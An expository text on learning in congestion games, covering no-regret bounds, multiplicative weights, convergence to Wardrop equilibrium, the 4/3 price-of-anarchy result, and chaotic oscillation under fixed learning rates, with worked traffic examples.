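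Non-atomic congestion games are more promising, and researchers often use them to test theories of learning. Players who move in small steps can approach equilibrium by descending the convex potential, and all equilibria have the same costs, so it hardly matters which one they approach. With linear costs, the optimum is also easy to compute and can serve as a benchmark for the cost of learning. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) traces many convergence results to the convex potential and a related monotonicity property. Games between large firms that split their traffic generally have no potential, even when costs are quadratic.

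### Regret

A player's regret after T days is the total cost she has borne minus the total cost of the best single strategy in hindsight:

regret = Σₜ (cost borne on day t) − minₛ Σₜ cₛ(t),

where cₛ(t) is the cost of strategy s on day t. Average regret is this amount divided by T. A learning rule is a "no-regret" rule if its average regret shrinks to zero or below as T grows, however costs change from day to day.

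Suppose that two roads cost 1 and 3 on odd days and 3 and 1 on even days. A driver who always takes the first road has an average cost of 2. Her regret is zero because always taking the second road would also have averaged 2, even though switching roads every day could have given her an average of 1. Monnot and colleagues made a stricter comparison when they measured Singapore students against the fastest student on each day.

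Having no regret is a modest requirement because a driver can meet it without knowing the cost functions or how other drivers choose. The guarantee holds whether delays come from other traffic or from roadworks.

### The multiplicative weights rule

One of the best-known no-regret rules is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. A player chooses strategy s with probability pₛ(t) on day t. After seeing the costs of all her strategies, she sets

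pₛ(t + 1) = pₛ(t) · exp(−η cₛ(t)) / Σᵣ pᵣ(t) · exp(−η cᵣ(t)),

where the sum runs over all her strategies r. The learning rate η > 0 controls how strongly she reacts. The numerator shrinks the weight of each strategy according to its last cost, and the denominator rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

Suppose that all drivers in Pigou's game use this rule with η = 0.2 and start with equal probabilities. If they randomise independently, half of them take each road on the first day. The costs are 1/2 and 1, so the weights become 0.5 · exp(−0.1) = 0.452 and 0.5 · exp(−0.2) = 0.409. Rescaling gives the narrow road a probability of 0.452/0.862 = 0.525. The next two updates work the same way:

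| Day | Share on narrow road | Average cost | Average cost minus narrow road's cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 0.752 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.755 | 0.184 | 0.592 |

The potential falls every day while the average cost rises, because the drivers start at the optimum and move toward the equilibrium as they learn. The narrow road's share reaches 90% after about 50 days but takes about 510 days to reach 99%, since drivers react less as the two costs get closer. The narrow road is the best single choice in hindsight, so the fourth column shows how much each day adds to regret. Total regret never exceeds about 3.5 hours, so average regret tends to zero.

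For any sequence of costs between 0 and M, a player with n strategies and equal starting weights has an average regret of at most

(ln n)/(ηT) + ηM²/8.

To prove this, let W be the sum of the weights without rescaling. After T days, W is at least the weight of the best strategy, which is 1/n times exp(−η · its total cost). Each day multiplies W by the average of exp(−ηcₛ(t)) under the player's current probabilities. By Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most exp(−η · expected cost + η²M²/8). Comparing the logarithms of the two estimates of W gives the bound.

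If the number of days T is known, the learning rate that minimizes the bound is √(8 ln n/T)/M, and average regret is then at most M√(ln n/(2T)). With two routes, a largest cost of one hour and 1,000 days, average regret is at most about 1.1 minutes a day. With a million routes it is at most 5 minutes a day, because the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of routes.

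The best learning rate is inversely proportional to M, so players facing larger costs have to react less to each minute of delay. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that play can oscillate or become chaotic if players keep their learning rate fixed while demand grows.

### Small steps and the falling potential

As the learning rate shrinks to zero, the rule turns into a differential equation called the replicator dynamic. If one unit of time is 1/η days, the equation is

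dpₛ/dt = pₛ · (c̄ − cₛ),

where c̄ is the current average cost in the player's population. Strategies that cost less than average gain players, and the others lose them. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, derive this limit and also explain how the equation can arise from imitation. If players meet in random pairs and the one with the higher cost copies the other with a probability proportional to the difference, the shares follow the same equation.

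The potential changes at a rate equal to the sum of each strategy's cost times the change in its flow. Since fₛ changes at the rate fₛ · (c̄ − cₛ),

dΦ/dt = Σₛ cₛ · fₛ · (c̄ − cₛ) = −Σₛ fₛ · (cₛ − c̄)² ≤ 0.

The second step works because the terms fₛ · (c̄ − cₛ) sum to zero within each population. The potential therefore falls at a rate equal to the variance of costs within each population times its demand, summed over populations. At the even split in Pigou's game, the variance is 1/16, so with η = 0.2 the predicted fall is 0.0125 a day. The actual fall on the first day is 0.012.

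The dynamic stops when all strategies in use have equal cost, but that state may not be an equilibrium. If every driver starts on Pigou's wide road, nobody ever tries the narrow one, because the dynamic never raises a probability from zero.

Starting with some players on every strategy avoids this problem. Let f° be an equilibrium, and measure the distance from it by D = Σₛ f°ₛ · ln(f°ₛ/fₛ), which is never negative. Under the replicator dynamic,

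dD/dt = Σₛ f°ₛ · cₛ(f) − Σₛ fₛ · cₛ(f) ≤ Φ(f°) − Φ(f).

The inequality is the same comparison of areas used to prove that equilibria minimise the potential, and that comparison works for any two flows. D therefore decreases at a rate at least equal to the gap between the current potential and its minimum. Since D(0) is finite and the gap never grows, the gap after time t is at most D(0)/t.

Real players update in steps rather than continuously. Krichene and colleagues proved that play under multiplicative weights still converges to the set of equilibria if the learning rates shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1/t or 1/√t on day t.

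### Near equilibrium on most days

Drivers are unlikely to all follow the same rule. The theorem that Blum and colleagues first presented in 2006 allows players to use different rules, as long as their average regret tends to zero. Beyond the usual assumptions of the non-atomic game, it requires only that the cost functions have bounded slopes. Play is then close to equilibrium on most days, meaning that the average cost is only slightly above the cost of the best routes at that day's loads.

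Blum and colleagues show that on most days each no-regret player's expected cost is close to that of the best route available. The same drivers also cannot lose out day after day. The result cannot be strengthened from most days to every day, because some no-regret rules use only the cost of the route a player took. Players following these rules have to try other routes now and then, and many may do so on the same day.

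The limit on slopes is necessary. In an example adapted from the paper, one road costs 0 up to a load of 1/3 and 1 above it, while a second road's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a load of 2/3. An exact split of 1/3 and 2/3 costs nothing. Suppose the first road carries slightly too much traffic on odd days and slightly too little on even days. About a third of drivers have a cost of 1 on odd days and about two-thirds on even days, so the average is 1/2. Staying on either road would also cost 1/2 on average, so drivers have almost no regret, yet traffic is never close to equilibrium. Very steep continuous costs have the same effect.

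To state the rate, let the total demand be 1, let each of m resources cost between 0 and 1 with slope at most a, and let no strategy use more than k resources. If average regret is at most ε, then on all but a fraction m(aε)^(1/4) of days, the average cost exceeds that of the cheapest routes by at most

ε + 2√(akε) + 2m^(3/4)(aε)^(1/4).

The fourth roots make this guarantee tighten very slowly. With the regret bound for multiplicative weights, it takes about nine billion days in Pigou's game to ensure that the excess is at most 0.17 hours on 90% of days. Blum and colleagues suspect that their bounds on daily play are not tight.

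Krichene and colleagues use the potential to prove a much better bound. By the comparison of areas, the gap between the potential on day t and its minimum is at most the actual cost that day minus what the equilibrium flow f° would have cost at that day's route costs. Playing f° every day is a fixed mixture of strategies, so it cannot do better than each population's best fixed strategy. The average gap in the potential over the days is therefore at most the average regret.

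In Pigou's game, the excess over the cheapest route is exactly twice the gap in the potential, so the same guarantee holds after about 4,800 days instead of nine billion. In the run above, the excess falls below 0.17 on the fifth day. The guaranteed times are so much longer because they apply to every sequence of play with that much regret.

When costs are linear, a resource's cost at its average load equals its average cost over the days, so the best fixed strategy in hindsight is also the cheapest at the average flow. Blum and colleagues use this to prove that the cost of the average flow exceeds the cost of the cheapest routes at that flow by at most the average regret. This bound has no fourth roots and does not depend on the slopes of the cost functions.

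### The 4/3 bound without convergence

The 4/3 bound extends to the average cost under no-regret play, and the proof does not require play to settle. Let f* be an optimal flow with loads xₑ*, and let f(t) be the flow on day t, with loads xₑ(t). The quarter bound from the short proof holds for any two flows, so on every day

Σₑ cₑ(xₑ(t)) · xₑ* ≤ C(f*) + ¼ · C(f(t)).

The left-hand side is what the optimal flow would cost at that day's prices. Let A be the average social cost over T days, and let R be the average regret added up over all players. Playing f* every day is a fixed mixture of strategies, so it would have cost at least as much as each population's best fixed strategy. This means that A is at most R plus the average of the left-hand side. Averaging the inequality over days then gives

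A ≤ C(f*) + ¼A + R,

and therefore A ≤ 4/3 · (C(f*) + R).

The original proof used the equilibrium condition only for the variational inequality, and low regret gives a similar inequality on average. The argument needs neither the potential function nor a limit on the slopes of the costs. For other classes of costs, the Pigou bound replaces 4/3. Blum and colleagues proved a version of this result for costs whose total x · c(x) is convex.

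Suppose that one unit of traffic uses two identical roads, each with a cost equal to its load. The optimum is an even split, which costs 1/2. If the split alternates daily between 60–40 and 40–60, the social cost is 0.52 every day and each road costs 0.5 on average, so the regret R is 0.02 and the bound is 0.69. If all the traffic uses one road and switches to the other every day, the social cost is 1, twice the optimum. Each road still costs 0.5 on average, so R is 0.5 and the bound rises to 4/3. Large swings can raise the average cost above 4/3 times the optimum, but only if players have substantial regret.

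### Smoothness

Roughgarden turned this argument into a general method in 2009, in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. As Piliouras and colleagues state the definition, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ (cost to player i of switching alone from s to her part of s*) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

At an equilibrium s, no player gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side. If s* is the optimum and μ is below 1, the price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ). In a non-atomic game, one player's switch leaves the loads unchanged, so the left-hand side is the cost of f* at the loads of f. The quarter bound then gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Atomic games with linear costs and players of equal size have λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives a bound of 5/2.

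The inequality holds for every pair of outcomes, so it also holds on average, and the same bound applies to mixed-strategy equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes from which no player can gain, on average, by committing to a single strategy in advance. The history of no-regret play, with each day weighted equally, is approximately such a distribution. This is especially useful in atomic games, where no-regret play may never approach a Nash equilibrium but the 5/2 bound still applies to its average cost.

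However, a bound on cost does not imply sensible behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues construct games and no-regret rules that lead players to use only strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Such play can have no regret because a player's regret is measured by comparing her whole history with one fixed strategy, and her choices may be correlated with those of others.

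### Learning from one's own trips

Multiplicative weights requires knowing the cost of every route, including those the driver did not take. Traffic services publish many of these travel times, but a driver without access to them has to try possibly slow roads on some mornings to learn how long they take. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, study travellers who decide how much experimenting is worthwhile.

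Each traveller starts with a belief about random delays on every road, observes delays only on the roads she uses, and chooses routes to minimise expected discounted costs. Travellers leave the population at random, and inexperienced ones replace them. The theorem concerns stationary flows, in which the choices of travellers of all ages reproduce the loads they are learning about. As travellers become more patient and live longer, these flows approach Wardrop equilibrium, regardless of whether patience or lifespan grows faster.

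Patience changes the delays, because more patient travellers experiment more, and this shifts traffic between roads. A proof that patient people learn any fixed set of delays is therefore not enough. Fudenberg and He prove that regret vanishes at a rate that holds for every possible set of delays. The result needs a restriction on initial beliefs, because some beliefs that rule nothing out can still keep an optimal learner on an inferior option forever.

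In one example, route A has a delay of 1 with probability x, the share of travellers who take it, and no delay otherwise. Route B always takes 1/2. Newcomers expect an average delay of 3/4 on A. If they are impatient enough, everyone stays on B and nobody discovers that A is empty and has no delay. As patience grows, the share on A approaches the equilibrium of 1/2. The average travel time is 1/2 both when everyone takes B and at equilibrium, so learning corrects the travellers' beliefs but saves them no time on average. The lowest possible average is 7/16, reached when a quarter of travellers take A.

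With average delays that are linear in load, the travel time of a stationary flow is at most 4/3 · (optimum + average regret), the same bound as before. Fixed marginal-cost tolls bring this travel time down to the optimum as patience grows. In the example, the toll is 1/4 on route A. If the planner sets the wrong tolls, the bound on extra travel time rises by at most twice the largest toll error on any route. The results do not show that a population starting elsewhere will reach a stationary flow, so lasting oscillation remains possible.

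Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study atomic games in which all players have the same strategies available and see only the costs and loads of the resources they used. They prove that the players' current mixed strategies, and not only their averages, converge to the equilibrium in which everyone randomises in the same way. The most that any player could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Everyone has to follow the prescribed algorithm and know the number of players, which is a stronger requirement than having no regret.

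### Learners of different speeds

An average over players can hide large differences in regret. Suppose that half of Pigou's drivers use multiplicative weights with a learning rate η of 0.2 and the other half use a rate of 0.02, all starting with equal probabilities on the two roads. Everyone eventually takes the narrow road and has the same travel time. But for small rates, each driver's total regret approaches (ln 2)/η, about 3.5 hours for a fast learner and 35 hours for a slow one. The fast learners move to the narrow road while it is still quick, and it has lost most of its advantage by the time the slow ones follow.

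Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, find this pattern in simulations of transport networks after new links open. The simulated commuters keep an estimate of each route's cost and usually take the route with the lowest estimate, but sometimes try one at random. The learning rate is the weight they give to the latest trip, and it can differ between groups that start from different places. Michailidis and colleagues measure efficiency by the "price of learning", the expected social cost at a given time divided by the optimal cost, and inequality by the difference in average cost between the groups.

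One simulation is a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, with 100 commuters from the west and 100 from the east. In the equilibrium calculations, which leave out learning, expansion appears to make the network faster and fairer. The total cost falls from 9,700 before the North–South line to 7,349 with it and 6,648 with a further planned link. The difference between the groups' average costs falls from 27 to 13.75 and then to 4.52.

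When commuters have to learn, an expansion can both raise efficiency and widen inequality, because the group that learns faster takes up the new routes before the slower group adapts. How far this applies to real cities depends on who learns quickly. Michailidis and colleagues treat fast learning as a stand-in for money, time and information, citing evidence that people in low-income neighbourhoods explore less, but they did not measure how quickly Amsterdam's passengers learn.

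## When learning oscillates or becomes chaotic

The convergence results in the last section need learning rates that are small or shrink over time. Drivers who keep reacting strongly to each day's costs can repeatedly overshoot the equilibrium and never settle. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) found cycles and chaos in a game with two players and two links. Chotibut and colleagues then showed that a continuum of drivers can behave the same way, even in a game where every equilibrium is optimal.

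### The two-road map

The basic game has two roads and a demand of N. If a share x of the drivers takes road one, that road costs αNx and road two costs βN(1 − x), where α and β are positive. These costs are proportional to traffic, so the price of anarchy is 1. At equilibrium the two costs are equal, so x = b = β/(α + β) whatever the demand.

All drivers start with the same probabilities and use multiplicative weights with the same fixed rate. Chotibut and colleagues multiply a road's weight by 1 − ε for every unit of cost, which corresponds to a rate of η = ln(1/(1 − ε)) in the notation used earlier. If x′ is the share on road one the next day, then

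x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) · exp(−η · (cost of road one − cost of road two)).

The difference in cost is αNx − βN(1 − x) = (α + β)N(x − b). Writing a for (α + β)Nη and solving for x′ gives

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))).

The traffic's behaviour therefore depends only on the equilibrium share b and the strength of reaction a. From here on, α + β = 1, so a is the demand times the learning rate, and doubling either has the same effect. Adding fixed costs to the roads changes b but not the form of the map, as long as both roads are in use at equilibrium.

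### Why drivers overshoot

Suppose road one is slightly too busy. Every driver sees that road two was quicker and becomes more likely to take it, without allowing for the others doing the same. A weak reaction brings traffic closer to equilibrium, but a strong one makes road two more overcrowded than road one was, so the next day's correction is even larger.

The slope of the map at equilibrium gives the exact threshold. When x differs from b by a small amount d, the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) differs from its equilibrium value by about d/(b(1 − b)). The update subtracts a · d from that logarithm, so the next day's difference is approximately

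d′ = (1 − ab(1 − b)) · d.

The difference shrinks if the factor in front of d lies between −1 and 1, that is, if

a < 2/(b(1 − b)).

For equal roads, b is 1/2 and the threshold is 8, which corresponds to a demand of about 796 when ε = 0.01. If one road carries 70% of the traffic at equilibrium, the threshold rises to about 9.5, or a demand of about 948.

On equal roads, the factor is 1 − a/4. With a = 2, the distance from equilibrium halves each day. With a = 4, the factor is zero, and traffic that starts close to equilibrium lands almost exactly on it. With a = 6, drivers overshoot, but each error is half the size of the last. With a = 10, each error is initially 1.5 times the size of the last.

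### Two-day cycles and chaos

On equal roads with a above 8, traffic from almost any starting point settles into a two-day cycle between a share σ and a share 1 − σ. Setting x′ = 1 − x in the map gives the equation for σ:

2 · ln((1 − σ)/σ) = a(1/2 − σ).

For a = 10 the solution is σ = 0.145. If 51% of the drivers take road one on the first day, the shares on the following days are 48.5%, 52.2%, 46.6% and 55.0%. The share reaches 85.2% by day 13 and then alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5%. The potential is still convex with its minimum at the even split, but each day's split falls on the opposite side of the minimum from the previous day's.

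Unequal roads allow more complicated patterns. If road one's cost rises twice as steeply as road two's (b = 1/3) and a = 21, traffic repeats every three days, with 4.7%, 95.3% and then 0.005% of drivers on road one. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for every b other than 1/2, a three-day cycle exists once a is large enough. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map from an interval to itself with such a cycle is also chaotic, and Sharkovsky's theorem implies that it has cycles of every length.

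Li–Yorke chaos means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. Two cities that started from such a pair of points would alternate forever between having nearly identical traffic and very different traffic.

This definition does not require such starting points to be common. In the example with a = 21, nearly every starting share leads to the three-day cycle, so a simulation looks regular even though the map is Li–Yorke chaotic. At other values, the irregularity is visible. In simulations with b = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues saw the equilibrium give way to a two-day cycle as demand rose, then a four-day cycle, and eventually traffic with no apparent pattern. The gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor approaching 4.669, a constant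 that also appears in many other systems as they become chaotic. For some values, such as b = 0.61 over a certain range of demand, two cycles attract traffic, and the starting share determines which one the drivers end up in.

They also show that, above the level of demand at which the three-day cycle exists, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of days. A history here records for each day whether traffic is near equilibrium, road one is overused or road two is overused. If traffic always settled, every history would end in an unbroken run of "near equilibrium".

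With three or more parallel roads, chaos occurs at high enough demand even if the roads are identical. The proof treats all roads but one as a single combined road, which carries 2/3 of the traffic at equilibrium when there are three identical roads. It covers only flows that divide the combined road's traffic among its component roads in equilibrium proportions, and it does not show that other flows approach these. The results also extend to atomic games with N players if all players start with the same probabilities and learn from expected costs.

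### Average flow and average cost

The average flow over many days always converges to the equilibrium flow, even when daily traffic is chaotic. Each day the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b), so after T days it has changed by −a times the sum of the daily differences x − b. If the starting share is strictly between 0 and 1, the share always stays at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1, because drivers return to a nearly empty road. The logarithm is therefore bounded, and so is the sum. The average difference is the sum divided by T, so it tends to zero as T grows.

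Averages can thus be misleading. An engineer who counted cars for a year and looked only at the totals might conclude that the roads were at equilibrium. But the social cost depends on the square of the load, so swings in opposite directions do not cancel. With α = 1 − b and β = b, the social cost on a day with share x is

N² · ((1 − b)x² + b(1 − x)²) = N² · (b(1 − b) + (x − b)²).

The optimum is N²b(1 − b), so the average cost divided by the optimal cost is

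1 + variance/(b(1 − b)),

where the variance is the long-run average of (x − b)². For a share that lies between 0 and 1 and averages b, the variance cannot exceed b(1 − b). The ratio is therefore never more than 2, and on equal roads it approaches 2 as demand grows:

| a | Demand if ε = 0.01 | Share on the busier road | Average cost ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 796 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 895 | 0.776 | 1.30 |
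| 10 | 995 | 0.855 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 1,492 | 0.972 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 1,990 | 0.993 | 1.97 |

Raising demand by a quarter, from 796 to 995, is enough to take the cost from the optimum to well above 4/3 times the optimum, the upper bound for equilibria with linear costs.

At a demand of 995, each road would cost 249 at equilibrium. In the cycle, the busy road costs about 425 and the quiet one 72. Most drivers are on the busy road at any given time, so the average cost across all drivers is 374. A driver who picked either road and never switched would alternate between 425 and 72, for an average of 249, which is a third less than the average for drivers who keep learning.

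### Steeper costs and another learning rule

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues extended the result for equal roads to costs of xᵖ. Above the threshold, traffic again settles into a two-day cycle from almost every starting point. As drivers react more strongly, nearly all of them end up on the same road on any given day, at a cost of Nᵖ instead of the (N/2)ᵖ of an even split. The ratio of average cost to optimal cost therefore approaches 2ᵖ. For degree four this limit is 16, while the cost of an equilibrium with such costs is never more than 2.15 times the optimum.

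Piliouras and colleagues' threshold is a = 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, which gives 4 for p = 1, instead of the 8 in Chotibut and colleagues' result. The two results agree because they define a differently. Piliouras and colleagues give each road a coefficient of 1 and define a as Nᵖη, while Chotibut and colleagues also multiply by the sum of the coefficients, which is 2 here.

Stating the stability condition in terms of the cost per driver at equilibrium avoids the difference in scale. On equal roads with costs of degree p, the equilibrium is stable if the learning rate times this cost is below 2/p. For the same equilibrium travel time, the learning rate at which drivers start to overshoot is therefore a quarter as high with degree-four costs as with proportional costs.

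When two unequal roads have costs of the same degree p above 1, the average flow may differ from the equilibrium flow. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the roads' average costs still become equal, so a driver comparing long-run averages has no reason to prefer either road.

Chaos also occurs with learning rules other than multiplicative weights. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) studies a wider family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) studies players who revise their choices by comparing strategies. Piliouras and colleagues added projected gradient descent, which subtracts the learning rate times the difference in cost directly from the share and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

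In one example, road two always costs 2/3, while road one costs 2x/3 when its share of traffic, x, is at most 0.7 and 5x − 3.033 above that. The learning rate is 1, so each day road one's share changes by the difference between the two costs. At a share of 0.1, road one is cheaper by 0.6, so its share rises to 0.7. It is then cheaper by 0.2, so its share rises to 0.9. At that share it is more expensive by 0.8, so its share falls back to 0.1. This three-day cycle implies that the map from one day's share to the next is Li–Yorke chaotic.

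An example of this kind depends on the sudden change of slope at 0.7. With two roads of linear cost, projected gradient descent makes each day's share a linear function of the previous day's, cut off at 0 and 1. This function never switches between rising and falling, so it can produce two-day cycles but no longer ones. The example therefore shows that chaos is possible under this rule, but not that it occurs with the linear costs of the 4/3 theorem.

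### The dispute over learning rates

None of this contradicts the theorems on no-regret learning, because a fixed learning rate does not guarantee that regret vanishes. In the two-road game, average regret per driver tends to N times the variance. For a = 10 and a demand of 995, that is about 126, the difference between the drivers' average cost of 374 and the 249 they would average by staying on either road. The general regret bound for multiplicative weights is 311 in this case.

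Sensible learners reduce their rates over time, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that this may take too long to matter. If the rate on day t is 1/√t, then a eventually falls below any threshold. With equal roads and a demand of 10,000, however, a reaches 8 only after about 1.6 million days. If demand grows in proportion to √t, traffic can stay chaotic for ever.

However, the length of the wait depends on the units. Suppose each road has a congestion delay of 10 minutes at equilibrium. Drivers whose rate is 1/√t per minute pass the threshold after 25 days. If the rate is 1/√t per second, they need 90,000 days, or almost 250 years. A rate of 1/√t is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the costs.

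Theorists usually deal with this by dividing all costs by the largest possible one. Chotibut and colleagues object that this only hides the problem, because regret is then a fraction of the worst possible traffic jam. If every driver in New York took the same road, the jam might last hundreds or thousands of hours, and a small fraction of that is still a long delay. This is a fair criticism of the general regret bound, which covers every possible sequence of costs, but it applies less to how quickly traffic settles in a particular game. On two equal roads, for example, the learning rate that minimises the regret bound over 1,000 days gives a = 0.15, whatever the demand, and the distance from equilibrium then halves about every 18 days.

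Piliouras and colleagues raise a different objection, that drivers could not find the right rate because it depends on total demand and on how steeply costs rise, neither of which a driver knows. But traffic can converge without the best rate. On equal roads, the equilibrium is stable at any rate below twice the best one, and a tenth of the best rate still removes 10% of a small error each day. There is less room for a rate that is too high. If drivers have the best rate for today's demand, they reach the stability threshold when demand doubles if costs are proportional, or when it rises by 19% if costs are degree-four.

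Fixed rates may also describe people realistically. A driver whose rate had shrunk almost to nothing would hardly respond if a road became permanently slower. The 2021 paper on follow-the-regularized-leader argues that people become more agitated as delays mount, so their reactions should grow with demand. Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant that learns only from its own choices failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules. However, Appavoo and colleagues blamed slow stabilisation, which is a different problem from overreaction.

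Letting the rate vary does not necessarily prevent chaos. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023), drivers adjust their rate according to the average difference in cost between the roads so far. When one road has been clearly better, they move towards it cautiously, and when the roads have been about equal, they raise their rate to explore. The average difference tends to zero even in chaotic traffic, so this rule sends the rate towards its highest value. The proof that chaos persists also assumes that the rate never falls below a positive minimum, which rules out the shrinking rates that would restore convergence.

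Under multiplicative weights, a delay from years ago counts as much as yesterday's, and small differences add up. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that chaos may disappear if drivers gradually discount old costs. Traffic can then settle at a point slightly away from the Wardrop equilibrium. As drivers respond more strongly to costs, this point moves closer to the equilibrium but becomes less stable.

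### When drivers do not all react together

In the basic model, all drivers revise their probabilities overnight, by the same rule and at the same rate. Instability does not require an extreme reaction. On identical roads with travel times proportional to traffic, it sets in once a difference of 10% of the equilibrium travel time lowers the odds of taking the slower road by 18%. If only a third of the equilibrium travel time is due to congestion, the same difference has to lower the odds by 45%, because the rest of the travel time does not change with traffic.

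Drivers probably don't all react in the same way. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) divides them into types with different learning rates and starting probabilities. It proves that traffic converges to an equilibrium if all types learn slowly enough, and that it is Li–Yorke chaotic if the roads differ and all types learn fast enough. With several types, many equilibria are possible because the types can split between the roads in different ways. The starting point and learning rates determine which equilibrium traffic can reach.

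These two theorems leave out the most realistic case, in which some drivers react quickly and others hardly at all. The slope of the map covers it. Let type i make up a share μᵢ of the drivers, with a reaction strength aᵢ and an equilibrium probability xᵢ of taking road one. The equilibrium is stable if

Σᵢ μᵢ · aᵢ · xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) < 2.

Stability therefore depends on an average of the reaction strengths, in which drivers with a firm preference for one road have little weight. Suppose nine in ten drivers never change road and are evenly split between two equal roads. The equilibrium then remains stable until the reaction strength of the other drivers reaches 80, instead of 8. Even beyond that point, the share of drivers on road one can only swing between 45% and 55%, which raises the average cost by at most 1%.

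The Singapore students' regular routes suggest that habit is common, and the laboratory groups moved towards equilibrium even though everyone chose at the same time. The language-model agents that saw full transcripts did swing between the roads about as widely as traffic does in the cycle at a = 10, but they followed no fixed formula, so the match is probably a coincidence.

Drivers who differ in how strongly they react can still produce chaos if most of them react strongly. Bielawski and colleagues simulated 999 types of driver with reaction strengths between 6 and 42 on roads with b = 0.3, where the threshold for identical drivers is about 9.5. After 20,000 rounds, the types' choices were still changing erratically from round to round.

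The average flow of the whole population still converges to b, whatever the mixture of types, and each road's average cost converges to its equilibrium value. The average flow of a single type, however, can differ from its equilibrium value. Bielawski and colleagues compare this with the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than a certain share of the population goes, for example 60%. In simulations with that threshold, attendance never settles but averages 60%. They also found that once the equilibrium is unstable, average cost does not always rise with the learning rate, and it can be lower when traffic is chaotic than when it cycles regularly.

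A shared navigation service could bring real traffic closer to the basic model. Michailidis and colleagues think navigation apps will probably use systems that learn in real time. If one such system gave thousands of drivers the same advice, they would react together, even if each would have been slow to change alone.

A planner could also try to damp the swings with a toll. In *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026), drivers pay a charge on a route while its congestion is growing, in proportion to the growth, and receive a bonus while its delay is falling. They then respond to roughly what the delays will be a little later instead of current delays. In the paper's example, the routes become equally attractive almost at once and drivers move between them gradually. The toll disappears when traffic stops changing, so it steadies the approach to equilibrium without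 changing the equilibrium.
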